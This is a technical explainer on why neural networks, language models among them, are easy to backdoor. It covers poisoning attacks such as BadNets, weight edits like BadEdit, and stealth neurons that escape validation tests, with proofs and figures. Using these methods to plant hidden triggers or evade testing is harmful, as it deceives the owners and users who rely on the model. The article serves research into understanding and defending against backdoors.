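# Why deep networks are easy to backdoor: high dimension, non-linearity and non-convexity, and whether the weakness is fundamental

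## What a backdoor is and how geometry is said to explain it

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers, game-playing agents and large language models, often with little effort. A common geometric explanation for this ease is that deep networks have room for an extra rule because they take inputs with thousands of dimensions, draw curved boundaries between categories and can end training in many different states.

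### How a classifier learns

Consider a program in a car that reads road signs. It is a classifier: it takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, here "stop sign", "speed limit" or "warning". A photograph reaches the program as a list of *d* numbers, one for each pixel and colour, which together form a vector *x*. A deep neural network processes *x* in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, adds some adjustable constants, and passes every result through a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers by zero. For layer *i*,

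*aᵢ* = φ(*Wᵢaᵢ₋₁* + *bᵢ*),

where *aᵢ₋₁* is the output of the layer before, *Wᵢ* holds the weights, *bᵢ* the constants, and φ is the non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per label, and the program reports the label with the highest score.

Training means finding good weights. Engineers usually start with random weights and a set of *n* correctly labelled photographs. The loss measures how far the network's scores are from those labels, added up over all *n* photographs. Gradient descent works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats.

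With only two labels, one score *f*(*x*) is enough, positive for a stop sign and negative for a speed limit. The inputs where *f*(*x*) = 0 form the decision boundary, the surface that separates photographs labeled "stop sign" from those labeled "speed limit".

### A sticker on a stop sign

Backdoors in deep networks entered the literature with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which examined the risks of outsourcing a network's training. The researchers took a standard traffic-sign detector and 8,612 images of American signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop signs, labelled those copies as speed limits, and trained the detector on the mixture. It then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered images.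 Accuracy on unaltered speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but accuracy on warning signs rose, which kept the average up. The researchers also put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified the photograph as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on face recognition, including one that used a pair of glasses as the trigger. The attacker knew nothing about the network or the rest of the training data and could only add a few photographs. Adding about fifty to a training set of around 600,000 was enough to make the system mistake more than 90% of faces with the trigger for a person the attacker had chosen.

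In both attacks, the attacker implants the backdoor by poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples. The poison fraction, π, is the share of the relevant training examples that the attacker controls, so it depends on which examples count as relevant. The fifty photographs make up less than 0.01% of the whole set, but all fifty carry the same person's name. The set covers 1,283 people, with about 470 photographs each on average, so roughly one in ten of the photographs with that name is poisoned.

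Two measurements describe the result. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, write both for a classifier with two labels. In road-sign terms, where the attacker wants stop signs to pass for speed limits,

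clean accuracy = ½ [ P(*f*(*x*) > 0 | stop sign) + P(*f*(*x*) < 0 | speed limit) ],

attack success rate = P(*f*(*x* + α*v*) < 0 | stop sign).

Here *v* is a vector of length one that gives the trigger's direction (which pixels change and in what proportion), and α is the trigger's strength. Adding α*v* is a simplification, because a real sticker covers the pixels beneath it. Chen and colleagues also tried a blend, in which the poisoned picture is α times the pattern plus (1 − α) times the photograph. They could use a faint trigger (α = 0.2) during training, when a person might inspect the pictures, and the full-strength one during the attack.

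By definition, a backdoor's behaviour must appear *only* with the trigger, so a high attack success rate is not enough to establish one. Chen and colleagues also tested the wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, which should never work. Another control is to test the trigger on a model trained on clean data. In a variant of the road-sign attack where any wrong answer counted as a success, the yellow square cut a clean detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and the poisoned detector's to 1.3%. Covering part of a sign therefore lowers accuracy somewhat, but the backdoor causes most of the drop.

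Networks without backdoors also fail on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has computed specifically to fool a finished network. Nobody planted this weakness, but Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that it can look very much like a backdoor in the network's behaviour. Their report concludes a US intelligence research programme that trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, to test methods of detection and removal.

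### Poisoning and direct editing

An attacker with access to the model can implant a backdoor without poisoning the training data, by directly editing the model's weights or architecture. Gu and colleagues already considered a contractor who sets the weights by hand. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also separates the two routes in its taxonomy of attacks and calls direct changes to a trained model "model poisoning".

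BadEdit, a method that Reese and colleagues describe, directly edits the weights in part of a language model, computing the new values from only fifteen ordinary text samples and their triggered counterparts. On models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, it often reached attack success rates near 100%, with a negligible drop in normal performance. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an attack that interferes even less. The attacker changes only how the random numbers for the first layer are generated, leaving the training data and the weight updates alone.

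To explain why direct editing works, it is enough to show that weights with the backdoor exist. An explanation of poisoning must also show why gradient descent reaches such weights when it runs on the poisoned data.

### High-dimensional, non-linear, non-convex

The geometric terms refer to two different spaces. In the input space, each point is one photograph, and the decision boundary lies there. In the weight space, each point is one complete setting of a network's weights. The loss landscape is the training loss plotted as a height above each point in the weight space. "High-dimensional" can describe either space. "Non-linear", as the explanation uses it, describes boundaries in the input space, and "non-convex" describes the loss landscape.

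High-dimensional data can leave many directions unused. If all the data on a sheet of paper lies along one straight line, the direction at right angles to the line is unused, and anyone can move a point that way without changing its position along the line. The sheet has only one such direction. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, and if the data varied along 50 of them, 734 would be unused.

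High dimension also makes almost all pairs of directions nearly perpendicular, and *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its analysis. Two random arrows on paper can meet at any angle, but in *d* dimensions the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√*d* in size. For 784 dimensions that is 1/28, which puts the angle about two degrees away from a right angle. An attacker who picks a trigger at random will therefore probably pick one that is almost unrelated to the difference between a stop sign and a speed limit sign.

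A two-dimensional plot can illustrate the role of non-linearity. The horizontal axis measures how much a sign looks like a stop sign, and the vertical axis measures how much yellow sticker it carries. A linear classifier separates the labels with a straight line. Its score is a weighted sum, so a given sticker shifts every sign's score by the same amount. A non-linear classifier can bend the boundary so that it runs straight up through the signs without stickers, then turns to put stop signs with stickers on the speed-limit side.

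Gu and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with a backdoor that depends on this kind of bend. A few bright pixels in the corner made it read each digit as the next one, with an average error of 0.56%. A linear classifier cannot do this, because the trigger would change each digit's score by a fixed amount, whatever the image. It would have to raise the score for 1 more than the score for 0, the score for 2 more than the score for 1, and so on, up to raising the score for 0 more than the score for 9, which is impossible.

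With just two weights, the loss can be pictured as the height of the ground at each point on a map. A convex landscape is a bowl, where a straight line between any two points on the surface never dips below it. If the bowl curves upwards everywhere, as it does for the losses that Flynn and colleagues analyse, there is exactly one lowest point, and the data alone determine the weights. A non-convex landscape can have several valleys, and the starting point may determine which one gradient descent ends up in.

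Even a very small network can have a non-convex loss. If a network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, and the correct output equals the input, the loss is proportional to (*ab* − 1)². The loss is zero at *a* = *b* = 1 and at *a* = *b* = −1, but not at the midpoint, where both weights are zero. Each solution is in its own basin, a connected region of low loss. For deep networks, finding the best weights is in general NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds, so engineers use weights from whichever basin training reaches.

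Non-linear boundaries and non-convex landscapes often occur together, but they are separate properties. Seddik and Seddik study a single artificial neuron with the score

*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + (β/2)(*u*·*x*)² + *c*.

The squared term curves the decision boundary, but if the direction *u* is fixed and training adjusts only *w*, β and *c*, the squared loss is strictly convex and has a single minimum. If training also adjusts *u*, the loss is no longer convex. These two cases roughly correspond to lazy training, in which a network's internal features stay almost fixed, and feature learning, in which they adapt to the data.

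### The argument in steps

Papers usually give the geometric explanation in passing, in a sentence or two. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) attributes backdoors to the "excessive learning ability" of overparameterised models, which have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit the clean data. Reese and colleagues write that spare capacity gives a backdoor "wiggle room" and obscures its traces among redundant weights, whereas a network that needs all its capacity for a hard task has little room for one. The full argument also involves non-linearity and non-convexity.

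1. High dimension leaves room that the clean data do not use. A trigger can point in a direction along which ordinary inputs hardly vary, and weights that respond to that direction can change without affecting ordinary inputs.
2. Non-linearity lets a model react to the trigger alone. Part of the network can stay silent on every normal input and take over the output when the trigger appears.
3. Non-convexity gives many solutions that agree on clean data and differ on triggered data. Low loss and high clean accuracy do not reveal which of them training has produced.
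4. Therefore a hidden rule is easy to implant and hard to see.

Manoj and Blum (2021) give the most exact version of the premise about unused room in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They describe a successful attack as "learning two classifiers in one" and measure the room by memorisation capacity, the number of extra, unrelated sets of inputs that a class of models can label in any way while staying correct on the clean data.

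Gu and colleagues illustrate the premise about non-linearity with two networks side by side, one that reads signs and one that only detects the sticker, joined by a final layer that lets the sticker detector override the sign reader. The contractor is not allowed to change the customer's architecture, so training has to make a single network do both jobs. In their poisoned road-sign detector, the researchers found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for visual features) that became active only when the sticker was present.

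The premise about non-convexity requires more than separate valleys, because a backdoor depends on solutions that give the same answers on ordinary road signs but different answers on signs with a yellow square. In the two-weight example, both valleys contain networks that multiply the input by one, so their outputs are identical on every input.

### Three claims in one conclusion

Backdoors are described as "easy to implant and hard to see," and writers commonly add that they are hard to remove. These three claims need separate evidence. The evidence for easy implanting is how small π and α can be while the attack still works and clean accuracy holds up. Detection depends on what a defender can learn from the training data or the finished model. A test of removal has to measure both how far the attack success rate falls and how much of the model's normal performance remains.

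A backdoor can be easy to implant and also easy to find. The TrojAI report describes an early round with language models in which the trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The model learned the phrase so strongly that, given only the word "mercury", it always supplied the other two, which made the backdoor easy to find. Backdoors in the architecture are another example, since a buyer can compare the network's structure with the published design.

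Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, even when the defender has already found it. A backdoor can also survive further training that isn't meant to remove it. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their poisoned detector of American signs on clean Swedish signs, which made the backdoor much weaker but did not eliminate it. The retrained detector scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a counterpart without the backdoor.

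### Fundamental weakness or artefact of training

Even if all three claims hold for today's networks, that might be only because of how people now train them. A weakness is fundamental if it survives every change of training method that keeps the model's useful abilities; otherwise it is an artefact of training. A single method that removes the weakness and keeps those abilities is enough to show that it is an artefact. Showing that it is fundamental requires an argument that covers all such methods, because however many defences fail, the next one might work.

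Memorisation is a plausible example of a fundamental weakness. Neural networks memorise some of their training data, which helps attackers reconstruct it. NIST cites a proof by Feldman that memorising training labels is necessary for nearly optimal accuracy on new data. Where the proof's assumptions hold, a training method that prevented memorisation would make the model less accurate on new data.

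Manoj and Blum give an example in which the weakness is an artefact of the training method. In their example, a linear classifier has far more dimensions than its data use, some boundary keeps every clean example at least a distance γ away, and the trigger moves an input by no more than γ. A training method that accepts any boundary without training errors will learn the backdoor without any visible sign. A stricter method requires every training example to be at least γ from the boundary. A stop sign and its stickered copy carry opposite labels, so they would have to be at least 2γ apart, but the trigger moves the copy by at most γ. With enough poisoned examples, no boundary meets this requirement, and the training error stays above zero, which warns the owner. On clean data the stricter method still finds a perfect boundary, so using it does not reduce accuracy.

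## Unused directions in high-dimensional models

The simplest kind of unused capacity is a direction along which clean inputs never vary. Even a model with two weights can contain a backdoor in such a direction.

### A backdoor with two weights

Suppose a classifier receives only two clean inputs: (1, 0), whose correct label is "positive", and (−1, 0), whose correct label is "negative". It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "positive" if the score is above zero. The second coordinate of both inputs is zero, so the second weight has no effect on clean scores. The weights (1, 0) and the weights (1, 1) both give the positive input a score of 1 and the negative input a score of −1.

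The attacker's trigger is the vector (0, 2), which is α*v* with strength α = 2 and direction *v* = (0, 1). Adding it to the negative input gives (−1, 2). The classifier with weights (1, 0) still gives this point a score of −1, but the one with weights (1, 1) gives it a score of −1 + 2 = 1 and classifies it as positive. The second classifier has a backdoor, and no test on clean inputs can reveal it, because both classifiers give those inputs the same scores.

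The empty direction alone does not create the backdoor. If gradient descent starts from zero weights and uses only the clean inputs, every update is a combination of those inputs, so the second weight stays at zero. A single poisoned example can make it nonzero. Suppose the attacker adds (−1, 2) with the label "positive", and the owner looks for the smallest weights that give every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative example a score of at most −1. Those weights are (1, 1).

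### Linear classifiers with spare dimensions

Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this example. They assume two labels, neither very rare, and a class of classifiers that contains a perfect one, *h*\*. The attacker knows *h*\* and the distribution of the clean data, and chooses a target label and a trigger. The trigger may be obvious, but it must not change an input's true label. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. The attacker then draws *m* random inputs that do not have the target label, adds the trigger to them, changes their labels to the target label and puts them in the training set.

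The owner may pick any classifier from the class, provided no other in the class makes fewer errors on this mixture. The attack succeeds if some classifier in the class fits the whole mixture without error and if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the owner's choice assigns the target label to at least a fraction 1 − ε of triggered inputs. With enough clean examples in the mixture, the owner's choice is also accurate on clean data.

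For linear classifiers, let the inputs have *d* dimensions and let all clean data lie in a flat subspace of *s* dimensions, with *s* smaller than *d*. Any trigger perpendicular to that subspace then works, once *m* is of the order

(*d* + 1 + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The proof constructs the backdoored classifier by adding a vector to the weights of the perfect classifier. The vector points along the trigger's direction and has length 2*R*/*a*, where *R* is the largest absolute score that the original weights give to a clean input and *a* is the length of the trigger. Clean scores stay the same, because clean inputs have no component in that direction. A triggered input's score moves by 2*R* towards the target label. Since it started at most *R* on the other side, it ends at least *R* on the target label's side. In the two-weight example, *R* is 1 and *a* is 2, so the proof adds (0, 1) to (1, 0),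 which gives (1, 1) again. A classifier that fits the whole mixture therefore exists. Standard learning theory then implies that, given enough examples of both kinds, every classifier that fits them all will label nearly all new clean inputs correctly and give nearly all new triggered inputs the attacker's label.

The number *m* does not depend on the number of clean examples, so the attack still works as the clean data set grows and the poison fraction π shrinks towards zero. But *m* can be large. For 784-pixel images with ε and δ both at 1%, the expression comes to about 79,000, before a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. It is so high because the guarantee has to hold for every error-free classifier the owner could pick, including very odd ones.

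Owners do not pick at random among error-free classifiers, and for a specific training method one poisoned example can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, study an owner who chooses the weights *w* that minimise

½‖*w*‖² + *C* · Σ max(0, 1 − *y* *w*·*x*),

where the sum runs over the training examples and *y* is +1 or −1 according to the label. The first term favours small weights. The second penalises every example whose score is less than 1 on its correct side, and *C* sets the balance between the two.

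The attacker adds a single example that lies entirely in an unused direction, at distance *r* from the origin, with the label +1. Clean inputs have no component in that direction, so the loss splits into two parts that share no weights. One part is the clean loss, and its minimum is where it would have been without the attack. The other part depends only on the weight *b* along the unused direction:

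½*b*² + *C* · max(0, 1 − *rb*).

If *r* is larger than 1/√*C*, this is lowest at *b* = 1/*r*, which gives the poisoned example a score of 1. The trigger is the poisoned example multiplied by *B*, the largest absolute value of any clean score. Adding it to an input raises the score by *B*, so even the most negative score rises to at least zero, which counts as positive here. The poisoned and clean models give identical scores on clean data.

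In this example, room in the input space is enough for a backdoor to fit, for training to produce it, and for behaviour on clean inputs to stay exactly the same. The classifier is linear, so its decision boundary has no bends, and the loss is strictly convex, so training can reach only one solution. Non-linearity and non-convexity may still help explain other backdoors, for instance those that treat different inputs differently, such as the one that makes a model classify each handwritten digit as the next.

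It is less clear how often real data leave a direction completely empty. Peinemann and colleagues suggest pixels that no image uses, table columns that never change, and images that occupy only a lower-dimensional part of the input space. The corner of a scanned digit, where Gu and colleagues put their trigger, is a plausible example of unused pixels. A lower-dimensional set of images may not leave any direction empty, though, because the set can be curved. The points on a circle, for example, form a one-dimensional set but use both directions of the plane.

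### Why a random trigger can work

In the cases so far, the attacker knows which direction is empty. Manoj and Blum show that with enough dimensions, the attacker can pick a direction at random, without knowing where the data lie.

The attack relies on random directions being nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. The squared coordinates of a random vector of length one in *d* dimensions add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/*d*. Any fixed direction can serve as the first axis, so the squared cosine between that direction and the random vector also averages 1/*d*. If *s* of the axes span the data, the part of the random vector along those axes has a squared length of *s*/*d* on average, and the rest points into unused directions. For 784-pixel images that vary along 50 directions, the part along those directions has a length of about 0.25 and the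 rest has a length of about 0.97.

An average does not exclude bad luck, but bad luck is also rare in high dimensions. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, gives the bound for a random vector of length close to one: with probability at least 1 − δ, the part among the data is no longer than a constant times

√(*s*/*d*) + √(log(1/δ)/*d*).

Both terms shrink as *d* grows. Manoj offers this as a mathematical justification for the observation that overparameterised models are easy to backdoor.

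The small part that does lie among the data can still cause trouble, because it moves an input along directions that matter for its true label. The proof therefore keeps it shorter than the margin γ, the distance between the correct boundary and the nearest clean input. For a trigger of length one, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ once *d* is of the order

*s* · log(*s*/δ) / γ².

With 50 data dimensions, a margin of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the required dimension is about 43,000, leaving out the constant. A colour photograph of 120 by 120 pixels has 43,200 numbers. The margin matters most, since halving it quadruples the required dimension.

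Near-perpendicular directions can also help an attacker when no direction is completely empty, but then the attacker pays in strength. Peinemann and colleagues let the single poisoned example point in a random direction. If its cosine with every clean input is at most τ in size, and no clean input is longer than *R*, the attack works when the poisoned example's length *r* satisfies

*r* > ½ (*n*τ*R* + √(*n*²τ²*R*² + 4/*C*)).

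When τ is zero, this formula reduces to the earlier 1/√*C*. Otherwise the required length grows with *n*, because each of the *n* clean examples may slightly counteract the poisoned one during training. With a thousand colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a random direction will almost certainly have a cosine below 0.1 with all of them. Yet for τ = 0.1 and *R* = *C* = 1, the formula requires a poisoned example a hundred times as long as the longest clean image.

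Anyone looking for outliers would notice such an example, and Peinemann and colleagues do not analyse detection. The formula also covers the worst case. In experiments on seven standard data sets, including spam emails, handwritten digits and small colour photographs, they reached attack success rates of 100% with far shorter poisoned examples and saw no loss of accuracy on clean data.

### Memorisation capacity

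Empty directions are one source of room. Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity formally for any class of classifiers, linear or not. Let *H* be the class, *D* the distribution of clean inputs and *h*\* the correct classifier. The class can memorise *k* irrelevant sets on top of *h*\* if there are *k* non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ with the following property. For every way of choosing labels *b*₁, …, *b*ₖ, the class contains a classifier *h* such that

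*h*(*x*) = *b*ᵢ for every *x* in *X*ᵢ, and

P(*h*(*x*) = *h*\*(*x*)) = 1 for *x* drawn from *D*.

The memorisation capacity is the largest *k* for which this is possible. The sets relevant to backdoors are the ones an attacker can produce, such as the set of all stop signs with a yellow square.

An attack is possible whenever the capacity is at least one, because the class then contains a classifier that is correct on clean data and gives the target label to every triggered input. This classifier makes no errors on the poisoned training set, so the owner's method will return either it or another error-free classifier. With enough poisoned examples, any error-free classifier the method returns will have the backdoor. If the capacity is *k*, the attacker can plant *k* different triggers at once, each with its own target label.

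The attack cannot succeed if the capacity is zero. Suppose it did. If triggered inputs occur in ordinary data with positive probability, a classifier that mislabels them also makes errors on ordinary data, so its clean error cannot become arbitrarily small. If they never occur in ordinary data, the backdoored classifier and *h*\* agree on clean inputs but label the triggered ones differently. The class can then give the triggered set either label without any clean error, so its capacity must be at least one.

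For linear classifiers with data in an *s*-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*, because each unused direction can carry a separate trigger. In the example with 784 pixels and 50 data dimensions, there is room for 734 separate backdoors. The capacity is at most the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

Manoj and Blum also give settings where the capacity is zero. One is trivial, because a class that contains only one function, which always gives the same answer, cannot learn anything extra. In a more informative setting, the classifiers are linear with a boundary through the origin, and the clean data fill a full-dimensional convex region (one without dents or holes) right up to the boundary. Tilting the boundary by any amount then moves it across some of the clean data, so every change to the classifier causes errors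 on clean data.

A linear model has no room for a backdoor only when the data leave neither an empty direction nor a gap in which the boundary can tilt. Suppose the clean inputs in the two-weight example are spread over two small discs around (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The data now vary in both directions, so no direction is empty. But the wide gap between the discs lets the boundary tilt, so the weights (1, 1) still classify every clean input correctly and still misclassify (−1, 2).

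For a more flexible class, even data that fill the whole domain may not be enough to prevent a backdoor. Manoj and Blum consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and classifiers that can switch between the two labels a limited number of times. If the correct labelling switches once and the class allows eleven switches, a classifier can memorise five isolated points, using two switches for each. Each point has probability zero under the clean distribution, so memorising them causes no measurable error. The classifier can do this because the class allows more switches than the correct labelling needs, not because of the dimension of the inputs.

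The impossibility result is also narrow, because an attack counts as successful only if the model's error on clean data is as small as the owner's data allow. Real attackers may accept a small loss of accuracy, as Gu and colleagues did with their road-sign detector. Zero capacity rules out a backdoor that loses no accuracy on clean data, but a defender would still need to know how much accuracy an imperfect one loses.

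### One neuron and a secret test set

An attacker who edits a model directly needs a change that ordinary tests will miss. *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020) proves that adding one neuron can be such a change. In the paper's setting, the owner checks whether the model's outputs stay the same on a validation set of at most *M* inputs, whose contents the attacker does not know.

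The attack takes place in a latent space, the space of vectors that a hidden layer of the network produces. In this part *n* stands for the dimension of that space, not for the number of training examples. The latent vectors of all validation inputs lie in a ball of radius one. The attacker draws a random point *z* from the ball and adds a neuron that contributes

*D* · max(0, κ (*z*·*x* − ½(1 + *c*)‖*z*‖²))

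to the output, where *x* is the latent vector of the current input, *D* and κ set the strength, and *c* is a number slightly below 1. When *x* equals *z*, the expression inside the brackets is positive, and the attacker can make the contribution as large as necessary. When *z*·*x* is no more than *c*‖*z*‖², it is negative and the neuron contributes exactly nothing.

The attack can fail only if the random point *z* has a validation input in a bad position, with *z*·*x* larger than *c*‖*z*‖². For *c* close to 1, school geometry shows how unlikely this is. The points *z* for which a given validation input is in a bad position form a smaller ball, whose diameter is the line from the centre of the large ball to that input's latent vector. The diameter is at most 1, so the radius is at most ½, and a ball of half the radius takes up only a fraction (½)ⁿ of the volume. With *M* validation inputs,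 the bad region takes up at most *M* times that fraction. As *c* approaches 1, the probability that the validation set reveals nothing is therefore at least

1 − *M*/2ⁿ.

With a validation set of a million inputs and a latent space of n = 20 dimensions, 2ⁿ is 1,048,576 and the bound is only about 0.05. At 30 dimensions the bound is 0.999. At 10 dimensions the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative. At 100 dimensions, an owner would need about 10³⁰ test inputs to bring the bound near zero.

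This backdoor is narrower than one made with stickers. It responds only to one chosen input and inputs close to it, whereas a yellow square works on any stop sign. It also needs some non-linearity. A purely linear addition would change the score of every validation input that was not perpendicular to *z*. The neuron avoids this because its output is zero below a threshold.

The formula 1 − *M*/2ⁿ seems to imply that a low-dimensional latent space protects the owner. A year later, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, showed that it need not. They draw *z* from the surface of a sphere instead of from anywhere inside the ball. If the sphere is as large as the ball, the neuron responds only in a thin cap at the ball's edge, and the attacker can make this cap as thin as necessary in any dimension. Let *g* be the sphere's radius multiplied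 by *c*. If the attacker can find an input that lands exactly on *z*, the probability of success is at least

1 − *M* · [Γ(*n*/2) / (2√π · Γ(*n*/2 + ½))] · (1 − *g*²)^((*n*−1)/2) / *g*,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. As *g* approaches 1, the last factor goes to zero and the bound goes to 1, for any fixed *n* of two or more. With a million validation inputs, 20 dimensions and *g* = 0.9, the bound is about 0.986, where the earlier one gave 0.05.

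High dimension still makes the attack easier. In three dimensions, *g* would have to be within about two billionths of 1 to reach a success probability of 0.999 against a million inputs. The neuron's weights grow in proportion to 1/(1 − *c*), so such an attack would need enormous weights, which an owner could spot by looking.

The attacker must also find a real input, such as an image, whose latent vector is close enough to *z*. Tyukin and colleagues calculate how the guarantee depends on this distance for 200 latent dimensions and 2,500 validation inputs, with *c* = 0.9 and a sphere with one third of the ball's radius. The error in the table is the distance from *z* as a share of the sphere's radius. The last column also assumes that the validation inputs are random and spread out enough that no small region holds more than a hundred times its share by volume.

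| Error in reaching the chosen point | Guaranteed success, any validation set | Guaranteed success, spread-out validation set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| 5% | 0.105 | 0.990 |
| 10% | none | 0.886 |
| 15% | none | 0.533 |

Without assumptions about the validation set, the attacker needs considerable precision even in 200 dimensions, but approximate aim is enough if the data are spread out.

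Adding a neuron changes the architecture, which an owner might notice. In experiments with image classifiers, Tyukin and colleagues therefore also overwrote an existing neuron. They chose the one with the smallest outgoing weights, whose loss would affect the network least. This worked consistently across networks trained from different random starting points. Overparameterisation matters most directly for this kind of edit, because the attacker needs a neuron that the network can do without.

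### Intrinsic dimension in language models

The theorems on poisoning and on editing use dimension in opposite ways. An attacker who poisons a linear classifier benefits when the data occupy few of the available dimensions, because the trigger lies in the unused ones. An attacker who adds a neuron benefits when the data spread over many dimensions, because the trigger lies among the data and the neuron has to separate it from them. A latent space with thousands of coordinates is little help to the second attacker if the network's latent vectors occupy only a small part of it.

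Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, therefore replace the number of coordinates by an intrinsic dimension, which depends on how well a single linear cut separates one latent vector from another. For two vectors *x* and *y* drawn independently from a distribution *D*, and a threshold *q*, it is

*n*(*D*, *q*) = −1 − log₂ P((*x* − *y*)·*y* ≥ *q*).

At *q* = 0, the event in the brackets is *x*·*y* ≥ ‖*y*‖², the same bad position as in the argument about balls. If the vectors fill a *d*-dimensional ball of radius one evenly, this event has probability exactly 2^−(*d*+1), and the intrinsic dimension is *d*. If the vectors bunch together, the event becomes more likely and the intrinsic dimension falls.

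Their edit gives a language model a chosen response to one specific prompt. In one block of the network, they overwrite the incoming weights of a little-used neuron so that it detects the latent vector at the end of that prompt, and overwrite its outgoing weights so that the model produces the desired response. The attacker needs no training data and can often do this on a laptop. The probability that a randomly drawn prompt sets off the neuron by mistake is at most

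2^(−(1 + *n*)/2),

where *n* is now the intrinsic dimension of the latent vectors that such prompts produce, at a value of *q* set by the neuron's sensitivity. An intrinsic dimension of 19 keeps false alarms below about one in a thousand, and 39 keeps them below one in a million. A second theorem gives the same bound for a fixed test prompt when the attacker randomises the trigger, for instance by adding random typing errors to an ordinary sentence. The intrinsic dimension that counts is then that of the possible triggers, which the attacker can choose and measure in advance.

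Sutton and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension in three language models, Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts. It was typically far below the number of coordinates, which is in the thousands for all three, and it was highest about halfway through each model. They also tested 1,000 single edits from each of two sets of factual prompts. When the edit was in a middle or later layer, almost no other prompt activated the neuron. In early layers, where the intrinsic dimension was low, the guarantee was weaker and the edits disturbed the model's other responses more.

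Intrinsic dimension depends on where a trained network puts its latent vectors, so layer size does not determine it. Sutton and colleagues conclude that training itself contributes to a model's vulnerability, which leaves open whether different training could reduce it. However, the method behind these attacks also lets an owner correct one false answer without disturbing the others, and its precision depends on intrinsic dimension too. A model that resisted the attacks by having a low intrinsic dimension would therefore also be harder to repair.

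## Which triggers work when the data fill every direction

Real photographs vary in almost every direction, if only because of camera noise. A completely unused direction may not exist, so an attacker has to look for directions in which clean inputs vary little.

### Variance, covariance and eigenvectors

The position of an input *x* along a direction *v* is the number *v*·*x*. The variance along *v* is the average squared distance of these numbers from their mean. The covariance Σ is a *d* × *d* table whose entry for two pixels is the average product of their deviations from their means, so the entry is large when the two pixels tend to brighten together. The variance along any direction *v* can be computed from this table as *v*·Σ*v*.

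The eigenvectors of Σ are *d* perpendicular directions that follow the axes of the data cloud. If the cloud is shaped like a cigar, one eigenvector runs along its length and the others point across it. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the variance of the data along it, and the data vary least along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

Two neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. The eigenvectors of their covariance matrix are then the direction in which both pixels brighten together, with variance 1.95, and the direction in which one brightens while the other darkens, with variance 0.05. Both pixels vary, so neither is unused. But a trigger of strength 1 moves an image by only 0.7 standard deviations in the first direction and by 4.5 in the second, which puts it far from nearly all clean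 images.

### How overlap limits an attack

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2024), Wang, Xian and colleagues prove how the success of an attack depends on this kind of separation. Their attacker poisons each training example with probability π, by adding α*v* and changing the label to the target, and later uses exactly the same trigger on new inputs. The model estimates the probability of each label, and its risk is the expected loss between its estimates and the correct probabilities. For squared error and similar losses, the upper bounds are

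risk on clean inputs ≤ (*R* + *C* · *h*) / (1 − π),

risk on triggered inputs ≤ (*R* + *C* · *h*) / π.

*R* is the model's risk on the poisoned mixture it was trained for, and *C* is a constant that depends on the loss. The overlap term *h* is the probability that a clean input lies at least α/4 from its class mean along the trigger direction, taken for the class where this probability is larger. The bounds hold if the two class means are at most α/4 apart in that direction.

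The denominators come from averaging. Triggered inputs are only a share π of the mixture, so a model can do badly on them and still have a low average risk. At π = 1%, the risk on triggered inputs can be a hundred times *R*.

The overlap term arises because some inputs could be either clean or triggered. If the trigger slightly brightens a stop sign, many ordinary stop signs will be just as bright. Given the poisoned data, the best estimate for such a sign is a compromise between "stop sign" and the attacker's label, which is wrong for both clean and triggered inputs. More training data usually reduce *R* but leave *h* unchanged. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds that include a term for how densely clean data fill the region where the trigger moves inputs, so a better proof could not remove the problem.

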